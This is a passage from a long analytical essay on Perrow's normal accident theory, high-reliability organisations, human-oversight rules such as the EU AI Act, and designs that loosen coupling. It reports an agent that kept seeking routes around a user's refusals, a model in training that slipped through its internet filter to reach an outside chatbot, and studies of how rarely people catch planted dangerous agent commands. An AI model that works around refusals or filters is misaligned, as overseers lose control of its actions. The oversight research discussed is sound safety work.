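Perrow wrote that if interactive complexity and tight coupling "inevitably will produce an accident", it is fair to call it a normal accident. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation example, objects that these two characteristics do not produce accidents on their own.

Taken literally, "inevitable" could describe accidents in any kind of system. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 years and a 99% chance in 5,000, whether it is a bakery or a nuclear plant. Perrow's theory adds something only if it claims that complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than other systems with similar hazards, or that safety measures cannot reduce the risk far because they add complexity of their own. PSNet makes the strongest version of the second claim, that a major accident becomes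 more probable over time whatever people do to increase safety.

In 1984 Perrow also forecast that the chance of a nuclear meltdown was "more like one chance in the next decade" than one in a million a year. *Sudden Unexpected Death and the Mammalian Dive Response*, a medical paper that applies his theory to the human body, quotes the passage. The Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986, but Perrow blamed it on avoidable mistakes, so his theory does not explain the accident that fulfilled his forecast.

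Perrow's doubts about the official estimates are better supported. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses predicted by nuclear safety analyses with recorded losses and found that the analyses had largely underestimated them. It also counted about 0.55 nuclear incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 a year from then until Chernobyl, and slightly more than 2 a year afterwards. Because the number of reactors changed over time, these totals do not show whether a typical reactor became safer.

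### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that could have failed disastrously but had not. Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they first studied the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

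Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, judged that flying from aircraft carriers took place in the most extreme conditions and the least stable environment of all the activities they studied. They thought Perrow's idea of normal accidents was well grounded in both experience and theory, but they wanted to know how some organisations avoided such accidents.

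Their answer dealt with the conflict Perrow saw between central and local control. In the organisations they watched, the hierarchy made decisions on routine days, but in emergencies and busy periods the people who knew most made them, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Crew members observed each other's work, and at least three people shared control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft. Weick argued that a shared culture of reliability lets an organisation be centralised and decentralised at once.

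Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), reply that these systems are safe because their designers made them loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits what passes between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it does harm. The Berkeley group studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when they can delay or divert their aircraft.

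The sailor's power to abort a landing depends on the same slack. There is little traffic around the ship, so aborting is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The pilots could not see the whole situation, and only a change to the runways or the procedures would remove the danger.

Dulac and colleagues conclude that the safety of these systems seems to support Perrow. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. Their argument is persuasive for air traffic control, but neither paper discusses Diablo Canyon as one of the systems the Berkeley group studied, and a nuclear plant belongs in the complex, tightly coupled category that Perrow considers dangerous.

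However, one plant's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe. If a reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, it would still have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year, researchers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

The definition of a highly reliable organisation is also a problem. Roberts once proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that in most hazardous work something could go wrong every second. Counted that way, a plant with one fatal accident a day would qualify, because it would have avoided an accident in the day's other 86,399 seconds.

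High-reliability status also does not seem to be permanent. APSF (2003), an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, published an account of the submarine Greeneville in which the crew's culture went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". Two crew members did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to.

### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

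In a 1993 study, the political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to the control of American nuclear weapons, including during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He collected a series of near misses and argued that added backups could make a system more complex and so defeat their purpose.

In 1979, data from a training tape entered the computers that warn of missile attack at the same time as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. This coincidence led the United States to begin measures to retaliate against a Soviet attack that was not happening.

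Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defences. The number of near misses does not show which reading is right. If there had been 20, each with a 14% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster every time would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. If each had a 1% chance, the figure would be 82%. Twenty near misses without a disaster are therefore consistent with a wide range of risks. How each incident ended is better evidence, because a safeguard that worked as planned is more likely to work again than a coincidence is to recur.

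### Vague terms and a theory that is hard to disprove

Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, has poorly defined main concepts and is of little use for policy. In *Issues in safety science*, he went further, arguing that it explains no real accident and that nobody can identify actual high-reliability organisations.

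The small number of accidents is the weaker objection, since Perrow thought system accidents were rare. It also seems too harsh to say the theory explains nothing about Three Mile Island, where the instruments hid the leak. The theory's vagueness is more damaging. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the chart would match the accident record partly because he used that record to draw it.

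Leveson and colleagues also think that Perrow compared the wrong things. Risk depends on what can go wrong as well as how often, and a teddy bear factory will not poison a town, however complex its machinery. Perrow also gave each industry one position on the chart, although plants within an industry differ in design. As a counterexample, they point to mining, which sits fairly low on the chart but has long been dangerous. They also object that Perrow rated manufacturing as safe despite the accidents at chemical plants. This is less fair, because the chart puts chemical plants in the dangerous cell.

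Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, argue that evidence cannot disprove the theory, for two reasons. A record without accidents never rules out a future one, and an analyst can usually draw the system's boundary so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident. During the Spanish blackout, for example, a relay that disconnected a solar plant protected that plant, so an analyst who looked only at the plant would see no accident. Silvast and Kelman still think the theory should be taught, because engineers and owners do not act as if it were obvious. Their objection applies to the literal claim that accidents are inevitable. Researchers who fix the boundaries and measure complexity before they look at the accidents can still test whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more of them.

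Complexity may also change from one hour to the next. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes the blowout at the Snorre A offshore platform. The planners had not considered the well work especially complex. Once gas was rising through the sea, the crew needed drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship bringing it might have ignited the gas. They had also shut off the main power, which they needed to pump mud, because it could have caused an explosion too. The case makes Perrow's idea more realistic but harder to test, since a researcher who rated the platform on an ordinary day would have put it in a safer cell of his grid.

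### Safety measures that do not add complexity

Perrow's case for a limit on safety rests largely on the weaknesses of backups and other added safety features. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, managers took comfort from a second O-ring, a seal meant to hold if the first one failed, but both failed.

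Leveson and colleagues accept all this but point out that backups are only one remedy, and one of the least effective and most expensive. Designers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Dulac and colleagues add that a ship needs lifeboats even if nobody can list every way it might sink. Few of these measures add much complexity, and some reduce it.

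Perrow can partly answer this, because simplifying a system or loosening its links moves it out of the dangerous cell, as his theory recommends. SINTEF summarises his advice as reducing complexity and coupling where possible, matching the organisation to whatever remains, and abandoning a technology only if it could cause a catastrophe and none of this can be done. The two sides agree on more than their language suggests, but they disagree about how often a safer design is available. Leveson has the better evidence here, since reactors in other countries use designs that differ from the American ones Perrow knew best. Even where a safer design exists, engineers cannot make an owner pay for it.

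### Risks that people knew about

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger, Fukushima and Three Mile Island but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They reject the idea that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. Several teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the problem with Challenger's O-rings. Boeing argued to regulators that the good record of a similar system in a military tanker was enough evidence for the 737 MAX's system, although the two differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

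Perrow agreed about several of these cases and left them out of his theory for that reason. The conflict is over Three Mile Island, his main example. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how staff there had handled years of minor faults with improvised workarounds, which gradually became standard practice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of Challenger for the way an organisation comes to accept departures from its own rules. The paper presents this as a complement to Perrow's reading, and the two are compatible. The workarounds help to explain why the plant was vulnerable that morning, and Perrow's theory helps to explain why its operators were confused.

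To show that ignored warnings cause disasters, one also has to know how many warnings people ignored without a disaster. By Dulac and colleagues' count, the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing flights with a problem not fully solved, for just over 4,000 critical components. If each waiver covered a different component, an inquiry into the failure of a randomly chosen component would have found a waiver about three times out of four. This does not excuse NASA for flying with thousands of open problems. But the fact that NASA knew about a problem explains an accident less well than it seems to, unless investigators can show that this warning stood out from the others beforehand.

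Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) examines an earlier stage, when armed forces buy and develop software. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in its software had grown during long continuous use. Specialists had already written a correction but did not prioritize it because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was "not 'normal'", since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

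Ding studied four other cases in detail: the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988; Patriot batteries that hit friendly aircraft in 2003; the destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017; and the software used in the 2021 airlift from Kabul. In the first three, contractors had developed the software in a fixed sequence, and users could comment only once it was too late or too expensive to make major changes. The Kabul software went through repeated revisions, which Ding credits with reducing the risks.

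Ding's explanation is convincing for Dhahran, where a few conversations with the soldiers might have exposed the false assumption. It does not refute Perrow, who would have classed a known software fault as a component failure, but it shows that both older theories miss much of the danger because they consider a system only from the time it enters service.

### The refinery study

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) found very few tests of the theory since 1984. The management researcher Frederick Wolf conducted the main one, using records from 70 US oil refineries for 1993 to 1997.

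*Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) explains how Wolf measured the complexity of refineries. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of process units, the pipes that link them, and nodes, where staff measure and control variables such as flow and pressure. An index of complexity estimated the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in, which grows quickly as nodes are added. If each node had three possible settings, 10 nodes would allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations and 12 nodes would allow 531,441.

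Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. Wolf also found a link between releases and the resources available to a refinery (p = 0.01). If resources made no difference, a link at least this strong would turn up by chance in about one sample in 100. Wolf suggested that budget pressure may create tight coupling that the process itself does not require.

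A further analysis of the 70 refineries, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, also linked resources to recorded injury rates. But it found no significant link between capital spending on health, safety and the environment and either outcome. This may mean that ordinary slack, such as enough staff and time for maintenance, matters more than special safety projects. Or refineries with bad records may have spent more in response, which would hide any benefit.

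Unlike most of the debate, Wolf's study compared plants with similar hazards by their actual design, as Leveson and colleagues ask, and did not select them for having suffered a disaster. Its weak point is the index, because a refinery with more units and pipes also has more places that can leak. If each unit leaked once in ten years, a refinery with 30 units would have three leaks a year and one with 10 units would have one, without any unexpected interaction. To support Perrow, releases would have to rise faster than the number of parts. Most releases are also much smaller than Perrow's catastrophes, and a plant's record on leaks may not predict its chance of a disaster. Sammarco adds that the index works only for refineries.

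### Newer tests

Three later studies test parts of the theory in other settings. Sammarco asked 32 people to operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system. *Mitigating supply chain disruptions* (Marley, Ward and Hill, 2014) analysed delivery problems between a steel processing plant and its customers. *Structural drivers of upstream supply chain complexity* (Bode and Wagner, 2015) examined what makes disruptions from suppliers more frequent.

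| | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sammarco | People found the more complex version harder to predict, observe and use | It measured opinions, not accidents |
| Marley and colleagues | Complexity made disruptions more likely; large stocks did not help and may have made them worse | It covered a single plant, which may have held more stock where it expected trouble |
| Bode and Wagner | Three kinds of complexity each raised the frequency of disruptions and strengthened one another's effects | Late or missing supplies are not disasters |

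All three studies support the idea that complexity causes trouble. The steel plant study is harder to reconcile with the theory's claim about tight coupling, because stock is a standard example of slack. Marley and colleagues suggest that low stocks make problems visible, so that managers fix them, and that firms should simplify their processes before they add slack. This may be right for late steel deliveries, but it would be dangerous to apply to cooling water, where the first visible problem could be a disaster.

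### The fall in airline accidents

Perrow classified aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, the combination he considered dangerous. Since then, airlines have added flight computers, collision warnings and much other automation, and crashes have become rarer. Leveson and colleagues call the accident rate of commercial aircraft remarkably low.

This is strong evidence against the claim that accidents become more likely whatever people do. It is weaker evidence that automation made flying safe, because engines, weather forecasts, pilot training and accident investigation improved in the same decades. Airlines also operate millions of flights a year, so they can learn from many small incidents, while the nuclear industry has only a few hundred reactors to learn from.

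Accidents can also become rarer overall while system accidents make up a growing share of them. Suppose a given number of flights once led to 100 crashes, 5 of them system accidents, and now leads to 10 crashes, 4 of them system accidents. Flying would be ten times safer, but system accidents would have hardly declined and would make up 40% of crashes instead of 5%. Perrow's narrow claim about system accidents could still hold in this case. Air France 447 and the two 737 MAX crashes, in which crews and automation responded wrongly to each other, might fit this pattern, but three crashes are too few to establish a trend. In all three, investigators also found weaknesses in design or training that people could have corrected.

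### What case studies can prove

Perrow began with disasters and the Berkeley group with organisations that had avoided them, so both chose their cases by outcome. Suppose that 90% of hazardous organisations train their staff constantly, and that the share is the same among those that later have an accident and those that don't. Researchers who visit only the safe ones will find constant training in nine out of ten and may conclude that it keeps them safe. Roberts acknowledges that most research on high reliability still selects cases in this way, and that the original project studied only parts of larger organisations, such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations.

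Hindsight adds a second distortion. Operators who break a rule sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one, and Leveson and colleagues point out that the information needed to tell which usually exists only afterwards. People also pick causes to suit their purposes. Hopkins (2003), in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, found that the parties to the inquiry into the explosion at Longford, Victoria, emphasised different causes according to self-interest, legal liability or the wish to prevent another accident. Spain's utilities and grid operator similarly blamed each other after the 2025 blackout.

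Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, call accidents the "most interesting and least useful" things for safety researchers to study. Accidents are rare, researchers nearly always see them through an investigator's account, and each can be interpreted in too many ways to decide between theories. Rae and colleagues would rather observe ordinary work. They apply the same criticism to normal accidents, high reliability and STAMP, Leveson's model, which many people have used but few have tested against alternatives. Leveson's objections to Perrow may be sound, but they don't show that her method prevents more accidents.

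Case studies can still prove that something is possible, and a single case can disprove a universal rule. For example, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although no part had broken, because its software mistook signals from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines too early. A case can also show how one step led to the next, especially where instruments recorded when each step happened. It cannot show how often such accidents happen, because that requires counting similar systems that had none.

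Even a correct account of an accident's causes doesn't show the best way to prevent another. Hopkins calls this the paradox of accident inquiries, because their recommendations need evidence from beyond the accident itself. Such evidence is easier to get for software because researchers can rerun an incident without the suspected hazard, which they can't do with a refinery. Wang and colleagues did this with AI agents.

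## Can rules that require human oversight deliver it?

Lawmakers rely on human oversight to safeguard automated systems, meaning arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop them. They have mostly chosen this safeguard without the kind of test that Wang and colleagues ran on AI agents. Rules can require a company to appoint overseers, train them and give them a stop button, but they seldom ensure that overseers have enough time. A person who has approved many harmless requests in a row may also let a dangerous one through.

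### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes among these the AI safety components of critical infrastructure where a failure could endanger lives. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that these systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The supplier must build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

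The company that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it and tell the authorities if it may be dangerous.

None of these duties applies yet. Lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (*Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS). The December 2027 date applies to critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use when the duties start come under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design, though special rules apply to public authorities. A private power company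 that installs an AI system in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside Article 14 for years. Aircraft and cars stay largely under their own safety laws.

Newer guidance for industrial plants is voluntary. In December 2025, CISA and other security agencies, nine in all from seven countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop" and to keep language models out of safety decisions. They also recommend setting limits at which the plant returns to conventional control, and training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as temperature or vibration. They list "tighter coupling of actions" among the ways AI could make a cascading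 failure more likely.

Grid and aviation rules are older and binding. US rules make the pilot in command "the final authority" on operating the aircraft. Airliners must have a quick autopilot disconnect for each pilot, and alerts that give the crew enough information to identify a problem. NERC's standards for North American grids require certified operators in control rooms, and emergency plans must include manual power cuts that staff can make in time. In May 2026 NERC also ordered seven actions on large computing loads, whose demand can drop or swing within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond. Those actions cover modelling, protection and control equipment as well as operations, so they don't depend only on people reacting quickly.

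### What an overseer needs

To oversee a machine, a person needs time to act, information about what the machine is doing, the skill to judge it, the authority to overrule it, and a way to stop it safely.

| | AI Act | Joint guidance for industry | Grid and aviation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | Extra points where a person can intervene, but no minimum | Grid: manual power cuts fast enough for the emergency |
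| Information | Output that overseers can interpret | Logs, dashboards and readings from other sensors | Aviation: alerts that identify the problem |
| Skill | Competence and training | Training, including ways to check the AI | Certified operators and licensed pilots |
| Authority | Power to ignore, override or reverse the output | Operators involved in critical decisions | Aviation: final authority for the pilot in command |
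| Safe stop | A halt in a safe state | Return to conventional automation or manual control | Aviation: a disconnect that hands the aircraft to the pilots |

The AI Act deals well with overseers' skill and authority but poorly with the time they need to act. Suppose an AI system controls the smaller tank from the first section, which overflows in 7.5 minutes when its operator needs 10 to respond. The owner could appoint a trained operator, provide a clear display and a stop button, and keep every log, and the tank would still overflow. A court might decide that an overseer who always acts too late does not oversee the system "effectively". But the Act contains no test for this, and the technical standards that could supply one are late, which is one reason for the postponement.

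Requiring a safe stop makes sense where a safe state exists. A pump can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a robotaxi that halts in front of a fire crew is safe only for its passengers. A supplier who knows the machine but not where it will be used may not know whether stopping is safe.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by a Canadian company, AECL, and a trained operator supervised every treatment. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. Leveson and the computer scientist Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found software faults that could produce a far stronger beam than the operator had ordered. The machine's designers had also removed hardware safeguards used in earlier models.

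The software often detected faults. For serious ones it suspended the treatment, and the operator had to restart everything. For others it only paused, and the operator could continue by pressing P for "proceed". The screen often showed only the word "Malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. Pauses were common, and one therapist reported about 40 on some days. Almost all were harmless, so operators learned to press P.

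In July 1985, in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused after a few seconds and displayed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the same thing happened again. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. In Tyler, Texas, the following March, the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was much too low. The operator pressed P and gave an already injured patient a second overdose. She could neither see nor hear him because the treatment room's video monitor was unplugged and its intercom was broken.

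These operators had the authority to stop and, in most cases, time to do so, but they lacked information because the machine indicated too small a dose when it had given an enormous one. The operators at Three Mile Island had the same problem.

Frequent false alarms make this worse. Suppose a monitor checks a machine 10,000 times, and 10 of those checks occur during a real fault. If it detects 9 of the 10 and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, the operator gets about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. An operator who dismisses every alarm is correct about 92% of the time but misses every fault the monitor found. The joint guidance for industry tells owners to compare false alarms with real ones in this way. A rule that requires only "a human in the loop" would not make them do so.

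### People who follow a machine's advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong automated advice, from errors of omission, when they miss something the machine did not flag.

How often people follow wrong AI advice varies a lot. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public did so in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, so overriding a machine does not prove good oversight. Behaviour also changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research in which judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back to their earlier habits. It also reports that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong answer.

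Effort seems to affect how well people check automated systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a better opinion of AI. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people skip independent checks most often under heavy mental load. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), and automation bias also appears when people have only one task to do.

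Making people decide before they see the machine's advice reduces over-reliance, but *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. Explanations can help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. The AI Act's remedy, awareness of the bias, looks weak beside these, since the Volvo drivers who hit an object they were looking at had been told to supervise the car.

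### Approving an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents ask their user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 98% were harmless.

In a more informative test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check built by Anthropic blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

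Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with its automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. This may explain why they caught so few commands at the start, but it explains the further decline less well.

People also added little as a backup to the automated check. They rejected 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, so the two together caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, people would have rejected 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, so the same commands tended to get past both.

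Outside experiments, many people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of its users had at some time bypassed permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything automatically. Other requests showed a command but not what it would do, so "python3 setup.py" looked routine although it could run anything in the file. In the small study behind *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read the requests carefully.

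Refusing a request does not always stop an agent from pursuing it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that after one software worker refused several requests, the agent kept looking for another route, until the worker could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. The study also cautions that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that learns a user's wishes from past approvals could wrongly treat these as signs of trust.

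### Green: oversight as an excuse

In a 2022 article, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that officials can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, but most research finds that people cannot do this reliably. Green argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it should have rejected because a person makes the final decision, and can later blame that person. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* calls the result a rubber stamp.

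Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and then provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

Experiments support part of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial gap in those decisions. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX is a similar case outside government. The company assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which allowed it to treat a system that relied on one sensor as safe enough.

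The AI Act partly addresses this objection. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so a supplier should not be able to use an overseer to excuse poor data or accuracy. But the article does not require evidence that the oversight works. Green's second demand, for such evidence, is the more useful one, since a company can produce it cheaply by planting errors and counting how many its staff find.

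### Elish: operators and blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and Elish argues that the nearest operator in an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, protecting the system and its makers. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. Amazon attributed the Kiro interruption to "user error", which is a newer and more debatable example.

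In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

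Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, so the driver did share the blame. But Uber had given the driver a task that people do badly, watching a machine that seldom fails, and only the driver faced criminal charges. By contrast, after two 737 MAX crashes, a House committee put much of the blame on Boeing and the federal regulator.

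Rules can shift some of the blame to those who designed the job. Under Article 26, the company must train and support overseers, and the company's logs could later show what an overseer had available. The joint guidance for industry is less helpful here because it states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" without specifying which humans.

### When people catch errors

People do correct machines. The crew that flew the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed switched off the faulty system, and Texas grid operators used the several minutes they had to prevent a total blackout. In both cases, the people in charge could see that something was badly wrong and had a remedy available.

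In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated AI agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. An automated reviewer blocked about 54%, but the difference is too small to rank the two with confidence. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules were set to "ask me each time", and of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

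The first group's 60% is more than four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. The figure was probably higher in Yan's study because participants had only 18 requests to consider, each request described the action in plain language, and more than a third involved an unwanted action. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones.

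Anthropic's own records point to the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, not danger. But plans come up less often, take a minute to read and concern something the user understands, and users can reject them before there is any work to undo.

As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving each step to watching the agent. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder on another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Watching can work for a mistake that develops over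 several minutes, but it would have been useless against the script that deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds.

A rule could require companies to measure these things. Airports already insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine, to keep staff alert and to see how many they find. A power company could similarly plant a few wrong recommendations among those its AI system makes late in a shift, then report how many the operators caught and how long they took. Article 14 does not require this, but the forthcoming standards could.

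## Which designs loosen the coupling, and what do they cost?

If a power company plants wrong recommendations and its operators miss most of them, it could train the operators further. It could also change the system so that a missed error does less harm or leaves more time for correction. Most such changes restore slack that someone once removed to save money.

### Removing the hazard

The surest method is to keep less of a hazardous material, which the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up as "what you don't have, can't leak". The pesticide plant at Bhopal stored tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical that it made in one stage and used in the next, and a leak in December 1984 killed thousands of people. Some manufacturers later began to make the chemical and use it up in one continuous process, so that little of it exists at any moment. Far less can escape, but without the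 storage tank as a buffer, a fault in the later stage soon stops the earlier one.

A substitute can bring its own hazard. In the 1930s refrigerator makers replaced poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safe in a kitchen but turned out to damage the ozone layer.

In AI, the hazard may be a model's connection to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in its internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Removing the connection avoids the need for a filter that closes every route. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its frontier models with no live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. The drawback is that models in training cannot practise on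 live websites. Stricter security also takes time to build, and in August OpenAI was keeping many workloads paused until it had moved them to safer environments.

### Spare capacity

Power stations across continental Europe together hold back about 3,000 MW, enough to replace the two largest generating units if both fail at once. Customers rarely notice when a large unit fails without warning. Holding back this capacity costs the stations the income from electricity they could have sold.

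A reserve covers only the shortage its designers planned for. Spain had lost about 2,000 MW, less than the reserve, when its grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, but it needed equipment to absorb reactive power.

Waits for staff and computers grow much faster than the workload, as in the robotaxi queue. When one worker handles jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of time the worker is busy. Cutting idle time from 20% to 10% saves a little on wages but raises the average wait from 4 job lengths to 9.

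People are also tempted to use idle capacity. Dulac and colleagues point out that an aircraft carrier is free to delay flights in peacetime, but in war that freedom has to compete with the need for speed.

### Separation into sections

In air traffic control, sectors and the spacing between aircraft give controllers time to correct mistakes. Airliners under radar control in cruise must usually stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A 5-mile gap closes in five minutes if one aircraft is gaining on another by 60 knots, but in about 19 seconds if they approach head-on at 480 knots each, so controllers normally assign different altitudes to aircraft flying in opposite directions.

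The low rate of mid-air collisions suggests that this works, although warning devices and better radar are part of the reason. It also limits capacity. If aircraft fly at 480 knots, a one-way route at a single height can carry at most 96 an hour with 5-mile gaps and 48 with 10-mile gaps. Each boundary between sectors also adds a handover, in which one controller may assume that the other is watching an aircraft.

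Separation keeps out help as well as trouble, as Texas found in the 2021 freeze.

### Automatic pauses

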